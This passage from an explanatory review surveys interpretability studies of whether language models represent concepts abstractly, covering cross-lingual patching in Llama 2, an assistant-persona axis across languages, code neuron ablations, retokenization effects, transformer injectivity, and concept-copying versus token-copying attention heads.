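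In three of these models, layer R lies only 21–29% of the way through the network. So an object can be recovered from an early vector even when the vocabulary lenses don't detect it. But the image doesn't prove that the vector already represented an elephant, because the model's remaining layers process the inserted vector and might derive "elephant" from information about a large land animal. Patchscopes has the same ambiguity, because it also lets the model keep computing after inserting the vector.

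Stricter tests gave weaker results. On a separate set of questions, the V-lens showed the unnamed object in 33% of cases, averaged over three models, compared with 3% when the request contained only the word. Braun and colleagues also wrote pairs of descriptions that ended in the same word, such as "trunk" for an elephant and for a tree. Both images were right in only 2 to 8 of 30 pairs, depending on the model. Results were much better for words with two meanings, such as "seal". Both images were right for 12.5 to 15 of 20 such words, averaged over two orders. The vectors evidently contain information about a word's meaning in context, but the method recovers unnamed objects much less reliably than it recovers the meanings of ambiguous words.

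In Show-o2, the V-lens showed the hidden object just before the answer for 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 and for none at layer 27. The lens hadn't simply stopped working at layer 27, because when an ordinary sentence named the object, the model could still draw it from the vector at that word for all 15 questions at both layers. The answer seems to replace the intermediate concept in the last few layers, much as it does in Claude.

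As labels, images work best for objects, and they can't show whether the model represents "sofa" and "couch" in the same way, because the same picture would fit both words.

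## Tests that keep the meaning and change the tokens

A lens can label a vector, but it can't show whether other words with the same meaning would have produced the same vector. To test this, researchers change an input's tokens, keep its meaning, and compare what happens inside the model. They have done this with translations, equivalent programs in different programming languages, and identical text split into different tokens.

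### The test and its baseline

The first step is to measure how similar the model's vectors are for two inputs with the same meaning. Suppose "book" and its French translation "livre" have a cosine similarity of 0.90 at some layer. This is weak evidence of abstraction if "book" and "citron", the French word for "lemon", score 0.85. Vectors in the same layer can be similar whatever the text is about, so the test needs a baseline of pairs with different meanings.

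We can work out how weak the evidence would be by treating each vector as the sum of three perpendicular parts: one shared by all inputs, one for the meaning and one for the language. If the length of each part doesn't vary between inputs, the two scores imply that the shared part makes up 85% of a vector's squared length, the meaning 5% and the language 10%.

| Pair | Parts in common | Similarity |
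|---|---|---|
| "book" and "livre" | Common part, meaning | 0.90 |
| "book" and "citron" | Common part | 0.85 |
| "book" and "lemon" | Common part, language | 0.95 |

Two unrelated English words would then be more alike than a word and its translation. A similarity of only 0.60 would be much better evidence if pairs with different meanings scored 0.10, because meaning would make up half of the squared length.

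Even a large gap shows only that the vectors share something related to meaning, which the model may not use. The second step is therefore to patch a vector between runs with different tokens and check whether the model continues as if its input had the same meaning.

### English words in the middle of Llama 2

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's Llama 2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One kind of prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" and leaves its translation blank. They chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English counterparts. They applied the logit lens at the last position and, at each layer, compared the probability of the Chinese word with that of "flower".

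They also measured what they call token energy, which is how closely a stream vector h resembles the output vectors u of the vocabulary's tokens:

E(h)² = average of cos²(h, u_k) / average of cos²(u_j, u_k)

A value of 100% means that h is as close to the token vectors as those vectors are to each other. The table describes the 80-layer model with 70 billion parameters. Its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the highest possible entropy is about 15 bits.

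| Layers | Entropy of the lens output | Token energy | Favoured word |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither |
| Next 30 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| Last 10 | Low | Rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

The same sequence appeared in the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. It also appeared when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese description.

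Wendler and colleagues prefer the interpretation that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts, and that these representations lie closest to English token vectors because most of the training text was English. Another interpretation is that the model translates its input into English, works in English and translates the answer back.

Both interpretations predict the same lens output. Suppose the output vector for "flower" is (0.9, 0.4), the one for its Chinese translation is (0.6, −0.8), and the model represents the concept as c = (1, 0) whatever the input language. The lens gives "flower" a score of 0.9 and the Chinese word 0.6. If the late layers then add (0, −1) because the output should be in Chinese, the scores become 0.5 and 1.4. The English word scores higher at first and the Chinese word scores higher later, although the model never translated anything into English.

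Wendler and colleagues argue that the low token energy supports their interpretation, because it means most of the vector lies in directions unlike those of typical tokens. But a vector that combined an English word with a lot of information about the context would also have low token energy.

The lens results may also depend on the tokenizer. When the model only had to repeat a word, English still came first for most languages, but the Chinese word rose together with the English one. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. If a Russian word has no token of its own, its concept has no single Russian token vector to resemble, so an English one may rank first by default.

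In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that models make key decisions in a space closest to English. They applied the logit lens to French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences and found that words with substantial meaning first appeared in a form close to English. Steering the models also worked better with vectors computed from English text than with vectors computed from text in the language the models were reading and writing.

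The steering result is causal, unlike the lens readings, but a vector computed from English may work better only because it contains less noise. The concept space that Wendler and colleagues proposed is also closest to English, so the two studies disagree more about whether to call the vectors English than about what the vectors look like.

### Moving a concept between languages

Patching can test whether the model uses a shared concept, without relying on a lens. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did this mainly in Llama 2 7B. In their example, they prompted the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian in one run, and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in another. They copied the stream vector at the last position from the first run into the second, one layer at a time.

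| Layer of the patch | Answer the model favours |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Patching the first layers doesn't change the answer. From Layer 12, the copied vector changes the output language but not the word, and from about Layer 17 it changes both. So information about the language reaches the last position in earlier layers than information about the word. This order seems to depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues cite a parallel study of factual recall that found the reverse.

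One possible explanation is that the model represents the concept in the same way for every language and then expresses it in the language requested. The other is that it represents the German word for "book" separately from the French one and has a separate translation mechanism for every pair of languages.

Dumas and colleagues distinguished between these by averaging. If the vector for a word in language i is a shared concept part c plus a language part l_i, the average over k languages is

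(1/k) Σ_i (c + l_i) = c + (1/k) Σ_i l_i

so the concept survives intact. If each language had its own representation, the average would be a mixture that no translation mechanism was trained to handle. They averaged the vectors for the same concept from prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian inputs. They then inserted the average into the French–Chinese prompt at the last token of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer onwards.

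The model translated the vector averaged across languages correctly, and gave the right Chinese word a higher probability than when the vector came from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in one pair of languages didn't produce this gain. Five other models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, also improved with averaging across languages. When the prompt asked for a definition instead, Llama 2 7B could define the averaged concept about as well as a word it had read normally.

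The experiments are good evidence that these models use a shared representation of simple concepts, although separate mechanisms could also pass this test if they were linear. Each of the five mechanisms would then receive a fifth of its usual input and supply a fifth of the score, leaving the total unchanged. But a neuron that fires only above a threshold might not respond to a fifth of its usual input, and separate linear mechanisms wouldn't explain why averaging would improve the result.

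These translation tests don't settle whether a model represents synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" the same way. Dumas and colleagues accepted any listed translation as correct, so "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" all counted as French for "shop". A representation could pass the test whether or not it distinguished these words. The researchers also left out concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", a feeling of solitude in the woods.

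*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic study that traced rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, found similar evidence when it traced how the model answers the same prompt in three languages. The circuits, or chains of features that lead to the answer, were similar in each language, according to Willison's (2025) summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

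### An assistant persona that varies by language

Concrete nouns may be an easy case. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, looked at something less definite, the character a chatbot adopts when it answers as a helpful assistant. They worked mainly with Qwen3-32B and represented this persona by a direction called the Assistant Axis:

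axis = average vector in the default state − average vector while playing other roles

They calculated the axis separately in 31 languages, using translations of the same 30 roles and 50 questions. The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

Two independent calculations of the English axis had a similarity of 0.969, and two of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886. If the underlying English and Swahili axes were identical, noise of this size would lower the similarity between them only to about √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.93. The observed similarity was 0.378, far below this upper baseline.

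Languages with a larger share of web pages generally had axes closer to the English one. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.62. The axes still shared recognizable content. When Yoo and colleagues broke each axis down into Jacobian lens vectors, the first vector chosen was for "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the languages. They conclude that the representation is partly shared.

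The result is evidence against a single assistant representation for all languages, but it is less clear evidence against abstraction, because the meaning may not have stayed the same. An AI model translated the prompts, and no human checked the translations. Qwen also fully adopted the assigned role in 82% of its responses in languages with plenty of web text, compared with 38% in those with little, although the axes followed the same trends when the researchers included every response. Training text in different languages may also describe different kinds of assistant, in which case an accurate model would represent them differently.

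### The same algorithm in different programming languages

Researchers can hold meaning constant more strictly with programs, because they can run two programs and check that both pass the same tests. Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, used solutions to the same problems in C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. They averaged each program's stream vectors over all tokens at a given layer, then compared the averages between languages. They also compared each program with a copy whose variable names they had replaced with random strings.

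In both comparisons, similarity was at or near its highest in layers 8–15 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers and layers 31–43 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's 64. Yin and colleagues call these "concept layers" and say they encode the algorithm independently of how the programmer wrote it.

But these comparisons have no baseline of programs that do different things. Two unrelated programs might also be most similar in the middle layers, and averaging over hundreds of tokens makes this more likely because it emphasizes whatever all code has in common. The renaming test also kept keywords and library names, so many tokens did not change.

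A separate test gives better evidence of a change in the middle layers. Yin and colleagues trained linear probes to identify each token's grammatical role in a program, such as part of a loop or a function definition. The probes did best in the early layers, worst around Layer 9 in Llama and Layer 36 in Qwen, and better again towards the output. This U-shape fits the weakest version of the mirror claim, that both ends deal more with the form of the text than the middle does. The middle layers may still contain the grammar in a form that a linear probe can't read.

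The researchers also looked for neurons that matter for one programming language in particular. They scored each neuron n for each language L by its activation a and by how strongly the loss depends on that activation:

score(n, L) = average of |a_n| · |∂loss/∂a_n| over programs in L

They then set groups of these neurons to zero. The table gives the share of problems for which Llama 3.1 8B produced at least one correct program in three attempts.

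| Neurons removed | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 34.8% | 40.9% |
| 315 specific to Go | 44.5% | 4.3% | 43.9% |
| 315 random | 48.2% | 32.9% | 42.7% |
| 4,656 specific to Python | 7.9% | 26.8% | 9.2% |
| 4,656 random | 37.8% | 31.1% | 37.2% |
| 12,087 important for all five languages | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12,087 random | 21.3% | 8.0% | 12.4% |

Removing the Go neurons left the model almost unable to write correct Go but hardly affected its Python, so the model depends on some neurons for Go alone. The Python neurons were less specific, since removing them harmed JavaScript almost as much as Python. The neurons important for all five languages seem to be indispensable, but they may do something as basic as keeping the output coherent, so the effect of removing them doesn't show that they represent algorithms.

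### The same text split differently

A translation or a rewritten program can differ slightly in meaning from the original, but splitting the same characters into different tokens changes only the tokens. Earlier experiments on single words found that models often recover a word from unusual pieces. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, studied whole prompts and how the effect of segmentation changes during training.

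They gave versions of OLMo-2 7B from different stages of training a set of programming problems, each split in the usual way and in many random ways. At each layer they plotted, they took the stream vector at the last token and calculated how far an alternative segmentation moved it:

x = h_alternative − h_usual

They calculated the length of the average displacement, which shows whether alternative segmentations push the vector in a consistent direction, and the variance, which shows how much the displacements differ from one another.

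Both fell substantially during training but did not reach zero. OLMo-2 was not trained on alternative segmentations, so it apparently learned from ordinary text to treat them more alike. The average displacement fell in every layer shown except the last (Layer 32), where it grew. Jain and colleagues interpret this to mean that the early and middle layers suppress sensitivity to segmentation, while the final layer accentuates it.

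However, as they note, "Layer 32" differs from Layer 31 only by a normalization, which rescales the vector. Suppose the vector has length 10 and the displacement has length 2 early in training, and these lengths later fall to 4 and 1.2. The displacement has shrunk, but if the normalization scales every vector to length 1, the normalized displacement grows from 0.2 to 0.3. The real normalization also multiplies each entry by a learned weight, which can enlarge the displacement further. So the growth doesn't show that a last stage of computation separates the segmentations again.

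The same problem affects the other layers, because the measurements there are absolute distances. Some of the decline could come from the stream vectors becoming shorter during training. A baseline of prompts with different meanings would show whether distances between segmentations shrank more than distances between meanings. Jain and colleagues instead compared the segmentations with typos, which followed a similar pattern, so the model may have become less sensitive to small disturbances in general.

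The model's answers confirm that it still depends somewhat on segmentation. Jain and colleagues let the fully trained model answer each problem several times, always choosing the most probable token, and changed only how they split the prompt. If segmentation made no difference, every attempt would give the same answer. Instead, the share of problems solved at least once rose with the number of segmentations, in both mathematics and programming. The model solved some programming problems only with an unusual segmentation, but on easy problems changing the segmentation could make its answers worse.

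### Why token information doesn't disappear

These remaining differences are what theory would lead us to expect. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a transformer almost surely gives any two different prompts different final vectors at the last position. With r(s; θ) for the final vector that a model with weights θ produces for prompt s, the result is

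s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ), with probability one

Prompts count as different if their tokens differ, so this applies to translations and also to two segmentations of the same text.

The proof starts from the squared distance between the two vectors,

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Transformers consist of smooth operations such as multiplication, exponentials and suitable activation functions, so D is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Finding one choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by making a head attend almost entirely to the first token at which the prompts differ.

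A model with a single weight θ illustrates the second case. If one prompt produces θ and the other produces θ², the outputs are equal only when θ is 0 or 1. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being either. Models start with random weights, so the same argument applies before training. The researchers then show that a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights but can't shrink a region with volume to a set with zero volume, so training doesn't make the outputs equal either.

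The theorem assumes exact real numbers and has exceptions. Two tokens with identical embeddings would be indistinguishable, and quantization, which rounds values to a limited set, could make two vectors equal. Nikolaou and colleagues looked for such collisions in several models by comparing the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. They also showed how to recover a prompt exactly from the vectors at all its positions. The method tries each vocabulary token in turn until one reproduces the first vector, then moves on to the next position.

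"Abstract" therefore can't mean that the vector has lost all information about the tokens. It can mean only that later computation doesn't depend on that information. If F stands for the remaining layers, and s and s′ have the same meaning, the requirement is

h(s) ≠ h(s′), but F(h(s)) ≈ F(h(s′))

The vectors (1, 0.001) and (1, 0.002) are different, but a neuron that reads only the first entry responds identically to both. Likewise, in token erasure at the ends of words, the vectors still differ even if a probe can't identify the tokens.

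By this definition, a representation can be abstract for one task and not for another. A model can ignore which of two synonyms the writer used when it has to explain a sentence, but not when it has to copy it.

### Separate heads for copying tokens and meanings

In their study of copying, Feucht and colleagues tested whether models use different components for these two needs. They ranked all of a model's attention heads by how much each one raised the probability of the second token of an upcoming name, and again by how much it helped copy the next token of a random sequence. They call the heads that rank high on the first list concept heads. Few heads ranked near the top of both lists, especially in the Llama models. The token-copying heads are also more scattered than the concept heads and more common in late layers.

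To find out what each group is needed for, they gave models a numbered list of ten words followed by a second list to complete. The second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies of the words in the first. In another version, both lists were random tokens. They removed the top heads from one ranking at a time by replacing each head's output with its average from ordinary text. The table summarizes the results for Llama 2 7B.

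| Task | Token-copying heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translations, synonyms and antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy falls |

Removing each set of heads damaged a different task, whereas we would expect translation to fail first in both cases if it were just harder than copying. The model could still copy English words after either removal, presumably because it can copy them token by token or through their meaning. Feucht and colleagues compare the model without token-copying heads to people with deep dyslexia, one of whom read "canary" as "parrot". Similarly, Llama 3 8B without these heads replaced a Python loop it was supposed to copy with a more compact expression that does the same thing.

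To test what the concept heads pass on, the researchers copied the outputs of the top 80 in Llama 2 7B from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one. When the word to translate in the first prompt meant "child", the model wrote the Chinese word for "child", so the copied outputs changed the concept but not the language. When the researchers instead copied the outputs of a different group, the function vector heads, from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model kept the second prompt's concept but answered in English.

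This result agrees with Dumas and colleagues' finding that concept and language can vary separately, and it also identifies components that carry each. The division isn't complete, though, because in both Llama models the same head ranked highest as both a concept head and a function vector head.

The synonym task comes closest to the question about "sofa" and "couch". It shows that the model needs concept heads to get from a word to its synonym. But the two words could still have different vectors, and the model could use a learned connection between them.

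These results suggest that the middle layers of Llama 2 work with both tokens and meanings. In the same forward pass, some attention heads can pass on a concept in a form that works across languages while others pass on the exact tokens. Copying random tokens depends on the token-copying heads, translation depends mainly on the concept heads, and ordinary English can use both.

The separation is less clear in some other models, and weaker for single-token words. In OLMo-2 7B, removing concept heads also impaired the copying of random tokens. In Pythia 6.9B, removing token-copying heads also reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the two kinds of copying may still be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. Some of OLMo-2's concept heads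 were good at copying single tokens earlier in training, which fits this suggestion, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia.
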